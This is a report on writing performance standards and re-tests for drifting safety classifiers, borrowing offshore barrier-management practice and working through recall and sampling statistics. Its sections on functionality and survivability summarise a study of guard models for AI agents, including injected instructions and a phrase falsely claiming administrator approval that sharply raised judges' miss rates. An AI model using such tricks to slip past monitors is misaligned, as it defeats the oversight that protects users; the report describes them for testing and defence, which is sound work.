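# Performance standards and verification testing for safety classifiers that drift

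## What barriers, proof tests and safety classifiers are

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores content for harm, so that a service can block an item, flag it or pass it to a human reviewer. Online platforms run these models on users' posts, and AI developers run them on the requests people send to a chatbot and on its answers. A classifier's accuracy changes over time as traffic changes, the service opens in new languages, attackers learn what gets through and vendors release new versions. The accuracy figures measured at launch therefore describe the system less and less well.

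Offshore oil and gas operators and chemical plants have an established routine for protective equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. They call each protective measure a barrier and give it an owner, a written performance standard and a schedule of proof tests. The petroleum rules do not cover content classifiers, but the working practice applies to them fairly well. The one large exception is that a classifier can get worse while nothing inside it changes.

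### Barriers, elements and owners

A barrier is a measure meant to detect a developing accident, stop it or limit its harm. This definition is close to section 5 of Norway's Management Regulations, which govern how petroleum companies manage safety. Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*, the regulator's text of the section with its guidelines, requires companies to have barriers that can at all times identify dangerous conditions, reduce the chance of an accident occurring or developing, and limit harm. The fullest explanation of the section is PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum Havtil issued under its former name, the Petroleum Safety Authority. The memorandum adds no legal requirements.

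PSA distinguishes barriers from what it calls the safe and robust solution, the design that keeps a plant out of trouble. Barriers are for when that design is not enough. By this distinction, training a chatbot to decline dangerous requests is part of the design, and a classifier that checks the answer before the user gets it is a barrier. The distinction matters because many people in the industry call anything that may help prevent an accident a barrier, which PSA points out makes verifiable requirements hard to write. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, define a barrier more narrowly still, as a planned measure for regaining control, or for limiting the consequences, once something has gone wrong. A content classifier fits either definition, since it has nothing to stop until a harmful item arrives.

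Gas comes up from the seabed to a platform through a pipe called a riser, and an emergency shutdown valve on the riser can cut the platform off from the pipeline. In this example, the barrier function, or the task of the barrier, is to isolate a leak. The barrier elements are the equipment, people and actions that carry out the function. PSA sorts them into technical elements (the gas detector, the control logic, the valve), organisational elements (the control room operator) and operational elements (what the operator does, such as pressing the shutdown button), and summarises them as "who does what with which equipment". A performance requirement is a verifiable requirement for the properties of an element, such as that the valve must close within a set number of seconds or that the operator must respond to the alarm within a set number of minutes. The performance standard is the document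 that lists a barrier's requirements, owner and tests.

For a content service, the barrier function might be to keep harmful items away from viewers. The technical elements are then the classifier and the code that acts on its output, the organisational elements are the reviewers, and the operational elements are their decisions on flagged items. An appendix to the memorandum describes a similar case. It treats the protection of a site against intruders as a barrier, with cameras that must detect a person walking, creeping or jumping in all weathers, and guards who must verify an alarm and notify the police within two minutes. The cameras must detect creeping as well as walking because intruders adjust to cameras, much as people who post harmful material adjust to classifiers. PSA considers the same principles equally relevant to cyber security.

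Section 5 places the duty on the operator of the facility as a whole, and PSA does not define an owner for a single barrier. It does describe what happens when a barrier has no owner. One discipline "owns" a safety-critical valve, another the instrumentation and a third the pipeline, and nobody has an overview of whether the barrier works. A classifier can have the same problem. An engineering team may look after the model, a policy team the definition of harm, an operations team the threshold and an outside vendor the updates. In this report, the owner is the one named person accountable for the whole barrier meeting its standard.

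Section 5 also requires staff to know which barriers are impaired, and the company to repair or compensate for them. Where an operator needs more than one barrier, the barriers must be sufficiently independent. Havtil explains that a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, and two classifiers that share training data are an obvious candidate for one. The process industry applies even stricter criteria before it credits a safeguard as an independent protection layer (IPL).

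### Hidden failures and the proof test

An emergency shutdown valve is open nearly all the time, so if it seizes, gas keeps flowing and production continues as before. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes two ways a safety system can fail. A safe failure causes a spurious trip, in which the plant shuts down unnecessarily, which is expensive and obvious. A dangerous failure may keep the system from working when it is needed, and it stays hidden unless built-in diagnostics reveal it. The probability that such a failure has occurred grows with time, and so does the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the barrier fails when it is needed, until somebody finds and repairs the fault.

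A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal failures that normal operation leaves hidden. To test the valve, the crew commands it to close and checks whether it does, how fast, and how much it then leaks. In Havtil's figures for 2025, 70 Norwegian facilities ran closure tests on their riser emergency shutdown valves, averaging about 12 tests each. The mean failure rate was 1.3%, better than the 2.0% average since 2007 but still above the industry's own norm of 1%. Operators need these tests to measure the failure rate because real emergencies are far too rare to provide an estimate.

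Proof tests also miss some failures. HSE lists some reasons: firing a canister of explosion-suppression powder destroys it, some components are out of reach while the process is running, and some test methods do not exercise every way the system can fail. Proof-test coverage is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test can find. Repeating a test often does not make up for poor coverage, and even a thorough test gives little assurance if it is run years apart. Kriescher (2025), in a doctoral thesis on the reliability of shutdown valves, therefore treats an effective test and a suitable interval as equally necessary.

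### How a safety classifier works

A classifier turns an item, such as a post, an image or a chatbot's answer, into a score. For example, OpenAI's moderation service for software developers gives each item a number between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and violence, along with a true-or-false flag. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the scores are calibrated to reflect the likelihood that the content matches the category. If the calibration holds, roughly 80 of every 100 items that score 0.8 in a category match it.

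Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. A lower threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. The choice is as much the service's as the vendor's, and OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

A low score can mean that the model did not check an item for a type of harm, rather than that it classified the item as harmless. Several of OpenAI's categories, including harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in them. A service that treats this 0 as a clean result has no barrier against such content in images, and its daily statistics will not show the gap.

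Five quantities describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. Recall and miss rate add up to one.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that is harmful. It can also mean the share of all views, which gives a different number when some items are more popular than others.

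Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which is a property of the traffic, not of the classifier. The worked examples all use an invented service whose users post 10 million items a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Of the 10 million items, 10,000 are harmful (10,000,000 × 0.001). The classifier catches 9,000 of them (10,000 × 0.90) and misses 1,000. It also wrongly flags 49,950 of the 9,990,000 harmless items (9,990,000 × 0.005). Precision is therefore 9,000 / (9,000 + 49,950), or about 15%.

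| Items per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 58,950 | 9,941,050 | 10,000,000 |

So about 17 of every 20 flags are false alarms, even though the classifier's error rates look respectable. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless items produces more false alarms than correct flags. The same imbalance makes overall accuracy nearly useless as a measure, because this classifier labels 99.5% of items correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

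Changes in precision can also be misleading. If the harmful share doubled to 0.2% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 27%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of missed items would double to 2,000 a day.

The two kinds of error correspond to HSE's two kinds of failure. A false flag resembles a spurious trip, because the person whose harmless post disappears may well complain. A miss resembles a dangerous failure. But a valve in good order should close every time, whereas this classifier misses one harmful item in ten even at its best, so a single miss doesn't prove that it has failed. The hidden failure to look for is a fall in recall below the level the performance standard requires.

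Such a fall can be very hard to see from the outside. Suppose the recall of the example service dropped from 0.90 to 0.80. The number of misses would double, from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, but the number of flags would fall by only 1.7%, from 58,950 to 57,950. Ordinary variation between days of the week could easily hide a change that small. A classifier therefore needs an equivalent of the proof test, called a re-test here, which is a planned evaluation of the classifier against its performance standard.

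### Decline without wear

Valves mostly fail because they wear out. HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2010) describes one that failed in the open position and left a platform without its primary means of isolation. The first indications were that rods holding the valve's spring in place had corroded, and the alert warns that such corrosion may be hard to see from outside. HSE's *Investigations into the immediate and underlying causes of failures*, prompted by a survey that found about 180 failures of riser emergency shutdown valves, identifies valve age as one of two themes in the causes. The valve's task stays more or less fixed, since it has to close the same pipe in its twentieth year as in its first. PSA does expect operating conditions to change over the life of a facility, though, and wants companies to check that their original assumptions still hold.

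A classifier's weights, by contrast, do not corrode. They are the numbers from training that turn an input into a score, and the same file will give the same item essentially the same score in ten years. But the items the classifier receives change, and so does which of them ought to count as harmful. PSA mentions, as one weakness of technical systems in general, that they may fail in situations nobody defined in advance. A classifier on a public platform probably meets several such situations a week, while a shutdown valve seldom meets one.

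A closure test repeated on the same valve a year later gives new information, but rerunning a classifier on the same test items gives the same result even if its recall on live traffic has changed. The rerun can show whether someone has swapped the model, but little else. Published test results also become outdated. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* states that its evaluations used the datasets available at the model's release on 26 September 2024 and do not cover more recent ones.

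A classifier's performance can decline for four reasons. One is distribution shift, which is a change in the inputs, in the share of them that is harmful, or in which inputs count as harmful. For example, an election brings new insults, a spam campaign raises the harmful share, or the policy team redraws the line between rude and abusive.

New languages are also a distribution shift, but they deserve separate treatment because an average over all traffic can hide poor performance in one language. OpenAI described its 2024 model as more accurate than the previous one, "especially in non-English languages", which suggests that the older model had the most room to improve in those languages.

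Safety classifiers face adversarial adaptation, which has no counterpart in the wear of a valve. People who want to post harmful material misspell it, rephrase it or hide it in an image until a version gets past the classifier, then reuse the trick and tell others.

A silent update is a change a vendor makes to a model without telling those who rely on it. The model's weights change, while the code and settings of the service using it stay the same. OpenAI warns that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration over time. But a service that chose a threshold of 0.7 with the old model cannot learn from this general warning on which day that threshold began to produce a different recall.

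## Writing a performance standard for a classifier

Nobody can tell whether a barrier has failed without a written description of what it is supposed to do. Britain's code of practice for offshore fire and explosion safety defines a performance standard as a statement, in words or numbers, of how a system, an item of equipment, a person or a procedure must perform. The operator uses it to manage a hazard throughout the life of the installation. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall, three HSE inspectors, quote this definition in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* (2025) and add that a barrier without a standard loses credibility. They found that North Sea installations generally had mature arrangements for equipment but lacked standards for the tasks people carry out.

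The rule "every post goes through our moderation model" requires a barrier without saying how well it must work. Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025), in *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, found the same problem when they sorted the clauses of an international security standard for industrial control systems. One clause requires the plant's owner to have policies for installing and maintaining malware protection, but the owner could comply and still have protection that catches very little. The next clause, on testing new malware signatures and installing them promptly, does affect how well the protection works. Published standards often include only the first kind of clause, so companies have to add verifiable requirements of their own.

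### The British and Norwegian criteria

British offshore law uses the term safety critical elements for the parts of an installation whose failure could cause a major accident or contribute substantially to one, and for those whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The definition expressly includes computer programs. It came in with the reforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. Richardson and Bowker, in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, set out five criteria that Step Change in Safety, a cross-industry body, recommends for writing a standard. A platform's firewater system illustrates them:

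- Functionality is what the element must do. The pumps must deliver a certain flow at a certain pressure.
- Availability is the share of the time it is ready to work. A pump in pieces on the workshop floor is not available.
- Reliability is how likely it is to work on demand.
- Survivability is how it performs once the accident has happened. The pumps may have to run after an explosion.
- Interaction is its dependence on other elements, such as the power supply.

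The regulator, HSE, lists only the first four criteria in its advice to inspectors, *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, and asks that standards be measurable and auditable. The fifth comes from industry guidance, including the Energy Institute's *Guidelines for management of safety critical elements (SCEs)* (2020), which uses the heading "interactions and dependencies".

Norwegian practice groups the requirements under functionality, integrity, and survivability or robustness. Hauge and Øien describe integrity as the barrier's ability to be present when needed, which includes both availability and reliability. For example, a limit on internal leakage through a shutdown valve is a functionality requirement, a maximum PFD is an integrity requirement, and a requirement that a wall withstand an explosion pressure of 0.7 bar is a survivability requirement. None of the three headings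 covers independence, which section 5 of the Management Regulations requires separately. The British list suits a classifier slightly better because it separates failing to score an item from scoring it wrongly. These failures have different causes, and wrong scores are much harder to see.

StatoilHydro, the Norwegian company now called Equinor, also graded its barriers. *Technical safety barrier management in StatoilHydro* (Ingvarson and Strøm, 2009) reports that the regulator required top executives to confirm that their installations were safe, with particular attention to barriers against large accidents. The company wrote a performance standard for each barrier, with requirements for function, integrity, survivability and management. Assessors then judged every requirement for design, condition and operation, and gave grades on a common scale, partly to decide which repairs should come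 first.

The same three questions work well for a classifier. For the recall requirement, the design question is whether the vendor trained the model on the kinds of harm the service's policy covers. The condition question is what recall the model achieves on current traffic. The operation question is whether the surrounding code uses the right threshold and acts on the result. A drifting classifier keeps its good grade for design while its condition gets worse. A classifier with good grades for both design and condition can still fail in operation, for instance because an engineer raised the threshold during an outage and forgot to restore it.

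Richardson and Bowker, of the consultancy Atkins, also recommend a layout. It starts with the hazard and the element's role, then gives the element's limits (what belongs to it and what does not) and its dependencies. Each requirement then has its own row, with the operator's and the independent verifier's checks beside it. ICorr's *SECEs Its time for a rethink* (2022), a set of slides from an Institute of Corrosion event in Aberdeen, shows the same columns in an emergency isolation standard from about 2019. The layout makes it obvious when a requirement has no test. Richardson and Bowker found companies whose verification was unconnected to the performance requirements, and others that had put existing maintenance routines in the column just to fill it. HSE reports a similar problem with maintenance systems. Operators cite the records as proof that the equipment is in good condition, but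 often the routines never checked the right thing. Many classifier dashboards, full of uptime and response times, probably have the same weakness.

### Functionality

For a classifier, the functionality requirement should state the harm definition, the languages, the media, the response time and the action that follows a flag. The harm definition needs a version number because an unchanged model can fall short when the policy changes. The media need to be listed explicitly because a service may return a low score for content it never examined, as OpenAI's does for images in its text-only categories.

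The definition should also name the class of violation, because a classifier can miss a much larger share of one class than of another at nearly the same false-positive rate. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, as a guard on AI agents, which are programs that send email, move money or edit files for a user. On a curated set of 60 agent actions, the classifier missed 15% of the policy violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, it missed 46% of 35 injected instructions and wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate requests.

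Ray attributes the gap to training, arguing that categories made for harmful content transfer only partly to violations of an agent's policy. That seems right, although the evidence is limited. With 35 items, a 95% confidence interval for the second miss rate runs from about 0.30 to 0.62. The two sets also differ in form, since the first contains complete actions and the second only the text of instructions. The comparison doesn't measure how well Llama Guard 3 handles the content it was made for, but it does show why a requirement such as "miss rate below 0.15" must also state what kind of item the rate applies to.

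A related experiment suggests that the standard should also state what input the classifier receives. Transferring money is fine if the user asked for it but a violation if the instruction came from a web page the agent opened. Ray built 123 pairs in which the action and the wording were identical and only the source of the instruction differed. A classifier that sees only the action cannot beat chance on such pairs. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, while one with 3 billion scored 56%, barely above chance. For a content platform, the standard might state whether the classifier receives a comment alone or together with the post it answers.

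The action after a flag usually involves people, so their work needs requirements too. Bunn and colleagues list six features of a human performance standard, taken from a white paper by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. They include who detects, decides and acts, how competent each person must be, how quickly they must respond, and how much error is tolerable.

Reviewer errors can lower the whole barrier's recall below the classifier's. In the example service, the classifier flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful items each day. If reviewers wrongly release 5% of those flagged items, another 450 harmful items reach viewers, and the whole barrier stops 8,550. The barrier's recall is then 0.855, although the classifier's is still 0.90. A standard therefore has to specify whether its recall floor applies to the classifier or to the whole barrier.

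### Availability and reliability

A classifier's availability is the share of traffic it scores. Server uptime is a poor measure of this, because a server can be up while requests time out, a new upload route bypasses the model, or files in some format fail to open. To measure availability, operators should compare the number of scores with the number of posts.

Suppose the example service publishes posts unscored when the classifier does not respond, and traffic is even over the day. A one-hour outage lets through about 417,000 unscored items, of which 417 are harmful. The classifier would have caught 375 of these, so misses for the day rise from 1,000 to 1,375. This assumes unscored items are no more likely to be harmful than the rest, which is optimistic if people have noticed which file formats the classifier cannot open.

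Reliability is the recall requirement, and it also needs a limit on the false-positive rate, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1. Gemma-2-9B, one of the general language models that Ray used as judges, missed only 1% of violations at one setting but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. Ray chose thresholds by a calibration method that guarantees a stated miss rate, provided that future violations resemble the calibration examples. To guarantee a miss rate of δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 known violations, or 19 for δ = 0.05. With fewer, it can guarantee that rate only by blocking everything. Ray had 35 violations and calibrated on half of them at a time, so at a target miss rate of 5% all 23 judges blocked every request.

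The requirement also needs a confidence bound. A one-sided 95% lower bound is calculated so that the true recall lies above it in 95 tests out of 100. If the example classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful test items, its estimated recall is 0.90, but the lower bound is about 0.84. If it flags 360 of 400, the estimate is still 0.90, but the bound rises to about 0.87. Only the larger test demonstrates recall of at least 0.85. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the service, but a good classifier can fail because the test was too small. Finding enough harmful items is difficult, since at a prevalence of 0.1% a random sample needs about 400,000 posts to yield 400 of them.

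### Survivability and independence

Just as a firewater pump has to work during a fire, a classifier has to work during an organised attempt to get past it and during a crisis that multiplies its traffic. These two conditions strain different parts of the barrier.

For the first, Ray added a short phrase to each of the 35 injected instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% to missing 80%. The results for the other three models were inconclusive. These were general language models prompted to act as judges, and a classifier trained against such tricks might do better. But adding one simple phrase lowered recall so much that recall on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to recall under attack. The standard should set a separate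 minimum recall for a specified list of evasion tricks, though passing would cover only the tricks on that list.

In a crisis, reviewing capacity is likely to be the weak point, and a load test that covers only the servers would miss it. Suppose traffic at the example service doubles to 20 million items a day and the harmful share rises to 0.5%, with the error rates unchanged. The classifier then misses 10,000 harmful items and flags 189,500 items (90,000 harmful and 99,500 harmless), compared with 58,950 flagged on a normal day. Unless the service can roughly triple its reviewing capacity for a few days, flagged items will either wait or go out unchecked.

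The fifth criterion becomes independence. The standard should list everything the classifier shares with the other barriers, especially the base model, training data, vendor and infrastructure. Any of these can lead to a common-cause failure. A second classifier built on the same base model may share the first one's blind spots, and a vendor that supplies both may change them at the same time.

Buying from a different vendor helps with the second problem more than the first. In Ray's study, judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels. Errors in the labels may partly explain this, but Ray could not rule out that the models share blind spots. Running the harmful items that the main classifier missed through the second one, and counting how many it catches, is more informative than knowing that the two come from different vendors.

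### A one-page standard for the example service

Hauge and Øien want performance requirements to reflect the risks of the particular facility. The recall floor should therefore come from the number of misses the service can tolerate rather than from the launch result. The example service gets 10,000 harmful items a day and decides it can accept at most 1,500 misses, so its floor is 0.85. Recall at launch was 0.90, which leaves some room for decline before a breach.

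The page starts with four entries:

- Barrier function: keep items that break the harm policy away from viewers.
- Owner: the head of content safety, by name, with a named deputy.
- Included: the classifier, its threshold, the code that acts on flags, and the reviewers.
- Excluded: private messages and live video, which need standards of their own.

| Criterion | Requirement | The team's checks | Independent checks |
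|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality, classifier | Scores text and images against the current version of the policy, in every listed language, within 2 seconds; withholds flagged items until a reviewer decides | Send daily test items for each language and medium | Send unannounced test items twice a year |
| Functionality, reviewers | Decide within 4 hours; wrongly release at most 5% of harmful items | Mix items with known answers into the queue | Review a sample of decisions |
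| Availability | Scores at least 99.9% of items each day | Compare counts of scores and posts | Recount one day per quarter |
| Reliability | Recall of at least 0.85 on live traffic, as a 95% lower bound, at a false-positive rate of 0.5% | Re-test every three months to begin with, and after any change to model, threshold or policy | Relabel a sample of test items without seeing the first labels |
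| Survivability | Recall of at least 0.70 on the current list of evasion tricks; 99% of items scored at double traffic | Run the attack list with each re-test; rehearse a surge yearly, reviewers included | Add new tricks to the list |
| Independence | Backup classifier shares no base model, training data, vendor or hosting with the main one | Update the dependency list at each contract or version change; run known misses through the backup | Confirm the list with both vendors |

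The figures other than the recall floor are also choices for this invented service, and would differ for another. Øien and colleagues allow the same barrier to have different requirements in different zones of a plant. Similarly, a children's section of the service might have a higher recall floor and allow more false alarms in return. Recall floors for individual languages would go in an annex.

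A re-test can end in three ways:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The lower bound is 0.85 or higher | The classifier meets the standard |
| The estimate is 0.85 or higher, but the lower bound is below it | Recall is unproven; the team labels more items within a week |
| The estimate is below 0.85 | The floor is breached; the owner starts compensating measures within 24 hours |

The middle row prevents arguments about whether 90 out of 100 is a pass. It needs the deadline because otherwise a classifier could remain "unproven" for a year.

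The compensating measures should be ready before anyone needs them. HSE's minimum record includes the safeguards for a degraded element, for example precautions arranged in advance for a fire pump outage. For the example service, the first measure is to run the backup classifier on everything the main one passes. The second is to send any unflagged item to a reviewer once it reaches 10,000 views. This limits the harm from misses but doesn't find more of them early. If a new version caused the drop, the owner goes back to the previous one, provided the vendor still offers it.

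Lowering the threshold is the quickest measure, but it gives the review team more work. Suppose recall has fallen to 0.80, and restoring it to 0.85 means accepting a false-positive rate of 1%. Flags would rise from 57,950 to 108,400 a day (8,500 correct and 99,900 false), almost doubling the reviewers' work. A standard can rely on this measure only if it also reserves enough staff to review the extra flags.

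Richardson and Bowker discourage putting such decisions in the standard. They find that the instructions clutter it and cover only a few situations, so they prefer a pointer to a separate procedure. That is sensible for a platform with dozens of possible combinations of impaired equipment. But a fall in recall is the failure everyone expects of a classifier, so the few measures above probably belong in the standard, with the detailed instructions kept elsewhere.

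### Comparison with published guidance

Ray proposes that any report on a guard for an AI agent should cover, at minimum, the policy and the trusted information available to the guard, the target miss and false-positive rates, the effect of blocking on later behaviour, the population behind any guarantee, and the allowance made for attacks. This is one researcher's proposal, but most of it applies directly to content classifiers.

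The second item is particularly important because developers often summarise a classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), which averages performance over all possible thresholds, while a service operates at only one. Three of the models in Ray's tests had nearly the same AUC, about 0.81, but visibly different recall at low false-positive rates. All three would meet a requirement for an AUC of at least 0.8. Ray gives a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% false positives as an example of a usable target. The form of this target is right, but its false-positive limit is too high for the example service, where 10% of harmless traffic is 999,000 false flags a day.

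The model standard above handles the third item only indirectly, by testing on live traffic. Blocking can change what arrives next. In 389 paired runs of an AI agent, a strict guard stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the guard in place, because the agent took a different route after being blocked. People similarly rephrase posts that disappear. Recall measured on traffic from before the classifier blocked anything can therefore be too high.

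Ray's minimum is for reporting a result, and it does not include an owner, a date for the next test or a response to a bad result. Vendors' documentation leaves similar decisions to the customer. OpenAI's warning about recalibration, for example, helps whoever writes the standard, but someone at the service still has to decide what recall is acceptable and who acts when recall falls below that level.

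### Common faults

The easiest fault to find in a standard is that it limits the average miss rate without limiting the upper confidence bound. Ray calibrated 23 judges to four target miss rates each, which gave 92 results. In 24 of them, the judge blocked everything. In 26, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate was at or below the target. In the remaining 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper bound did not, so a standard based only on averages would have passed them all. One of these had a measured miss rate of 0.138 and an upper bound of 0.264, against a target of 0.20.

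A second fault is to divide responsibility between the vendor and the service without making anyone accountable for recall. The vendor is responsible for the model and the service for its threshold, so each can blame the other when recall falls after an update. Offshore operators have a related problem when an installation changes hands and the design documents get lost. According to Richardson and Bowker, the new operator then often has to argue indirectly that its equipment complies, by comparing it with similar equipment elsewhere. A service that buys a classifier starts in that position if the vendor does not disclose the training data. The classifier's owner at the service cannot control the vendor's model but can still be accountable for measuring recall, requiring notice of changes in the contract and having a replacement ready.

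Launch documents also tend to stay in use as operating standards. Richardson and Bowker found that operators had kept using design standards unchanged after an installation entered service, in at least one case for several years. A design standard describes what engineers should build, while an operating standard describes how the operator knows that it still works. A classifier's launch evaluation is its design standard. If it reports a recall of 0.90 at launch but sets no date for the next test, using it as the operating standard repeats the same mistake.

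A public benchmark is the worst substitute for a re-test, partly because its mix of items differs from real traffic. In the AgentDojo set that Ray used, 35 of 132 items (27%) were violations. If a classifier with Llama Guard 3's error rates ran on that set, about two thirds of its flags would be correct. On the example service's traffic, where 0.1% of items are harmful, the same error rates would produce 5,400 correct flags and 999,000 false ones a day, or about one correct flag in 186.

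## Measuring how much harmful content gets through

The example standard requires a recall of at least 0.85 on live traffic, but the service cannot calculate its recall from its logs. Reviewers check all 58,950 items the classifier flags each day, so the service knows how many flags were correct, but nobody checks the 9,941,050 items that pass. About 1,000 of those, or 0.01%, are harmful, and the service has to estimate that number without reading every item that passes.

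### Estimating misses from a random sample

The basic method is to label a random sample of the passed items and scale up the result:

1. Fix the period, the version of the harm policy and the number of items to label.
2. Draw items at random from everything the classifier did not flag, including items it never scored, and save a copy of each at once.
3. Have reviewers label the items without seeing the scores.
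4. Multiply the share they label harmful by the number of passed items. This is the estimated number of misses.
5. Count the harmful items among the flags.
6. Divide the harmful flags by the sum of harmful flags and estimated misses. This is the estimated recall.
7. Repeat step 6 with the upper and lower confidence limits for the misses, which gives an interval for recall.

If labeling n of the N passed items reveals k misses, the estimated number of misses is M = N × k/n. The estimated recall is C / (C + M), where C is the number of harmful items among those flagged. For the example service, C is 9,000 and M should be near 1,000, which gives a recall of about 0.90.

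The saved copies in step 2 matter because users delete posts and moderators remove reported ones, and those posts are more likely than average to be harmful. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes a similar problem at YouTube. If harmful videos take longer to review, an estimate computed too early will be too low, so the team should wait until few verdicts are missing.

Step 5 can also give a misleading recall when reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly release 5% of the harmful flags, using only the 8,550 they confirm as C gives a recall of 0.895. This is neither the classifier's recall nor the whole barrier's, because the calculation leaves out the 450 harmful items they released. Relabelling a sample of released items is a fairly easy way to find these errors. Reviewers release 50,400 items a day, of which 0.9% are harmful, so relabelling 5,000 should find about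 45.

The passed items are much harder. A sample of 10,000 contains one miss on average, and the estimate depends almost entirely on luck:

| Misses found in 10,000 labels | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.90 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.94 |

The true recall is 0.90 in every row. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns about the case in the first row, where a small sample makes recall look perfect.

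The precision of the estimated miss rate depends on the number of misses found, because the relative standard error of a count k is about 1/√k. A 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires 1.96/√k = 0.20, so k is 96. At a miss rate of 0.01%, finding 96 misses takes roughly 950,000 labels, as many items as the service's reviewers handle in 16 ordinary days. The interval for recall would then run from about 0.88 to 0.92.

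The standard doesn't require that much precision. With 9,000 harmful items caught, recall is at least 0.85 if there are no more than about 1,588 misses. (The standard's figure of 1,500 is for a day with 10,000 harmful items in total.) If reviewers label 140,000 items and find 14 misses, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1,550 misses, and the classifier passes. Spread over the three months between re-tests, this is about 1,560 labels a day, which adds less than 3% to the reviewers' normal work. The result is then a three-month average, which can hide a recent fall in recall. The sample of 140,000 is also close to the minimum. With a fifteenth miss, the test would no longer show that recall is at least 0.85, and a classifier with a true recall of 0.90 would have at least fifteen misses in more than four re-tests out of ten.

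### When the sample contains no misses

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n labels contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on auditing recall, cites the classic medical article on the subject, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983 under the title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

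So if 30,000 labeled items that passed the classifier include no misses, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.01% of passed items are harmful. For the example service, this would mean at most about 990 misses a day and a recall of at least 0.90. But the service would get this result only about 5% of the time, because 30,000 of its passed items contain about three misses on average. The rule is more useful for very rare harms. Meta publishes only an upper limit for harms that its samples catch too rarely to estimate. Its example is a limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda.

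Lawyers met these problems earlier, when searching large document collections for material relevant to a lawsuit. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the eDiscovery industry, criticizes vendors for exaggerating how accurately sampling can estimate recall. They advertise a "margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level", which means only that they used a random sample of about 2,400. If the example service's team drew a sample of that size from its passed items, it would find no misses nearly four times out of five. The team could then announce a recall of 1.00, although the rule of three would support only a claim of at least 0.42.

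The example standard tells the team to label more items when recall is unproven. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that an interval is biased if the same sample both decides when to stop and supplies the reported result. A team that keeps labelling until the lower bound on recall exceeds 0.85 will therefore pass some classifiers that should fail. The simplest remedy is to allow one extra round, fix its size in advance and use a 97.5% bound for both checks. The total chance of a wrong pass is then at most 5%.

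### Appeals and user reports

Platforms collect many appeals without paying for labelling. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures under the EU's online-safety law, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Users choose which decisions to appeal, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

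Mistakes are much less common in random samples of decisions. Meta labels a sample of its enforcement actions, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts their precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about 8 or 9 in 100 were mistakes. The highest figure is from the European Commission, which reports that out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The three figures cover different platforms and periods, but they differ in the way one would expect if people mostly pursue the cases they think they can win.

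A more basic problem is that appeals don't reveal misses, because someone whose harmful post stays up has no reason to appeal. A classifier could miss half of all harmful content without any change in the number of appeals.

User reports include harmful content that a classifier missed, but only if somebody saw it, recognised it and bothered to report it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. They note that users under-report many harms, and that some seek out harmful content and so don't report it. Across Pinterest's policies, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with the amount of harmful content in random samples. Reports are also open to abuse, and YouTube excludes suspiciously high volumes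 of flags from its published data.

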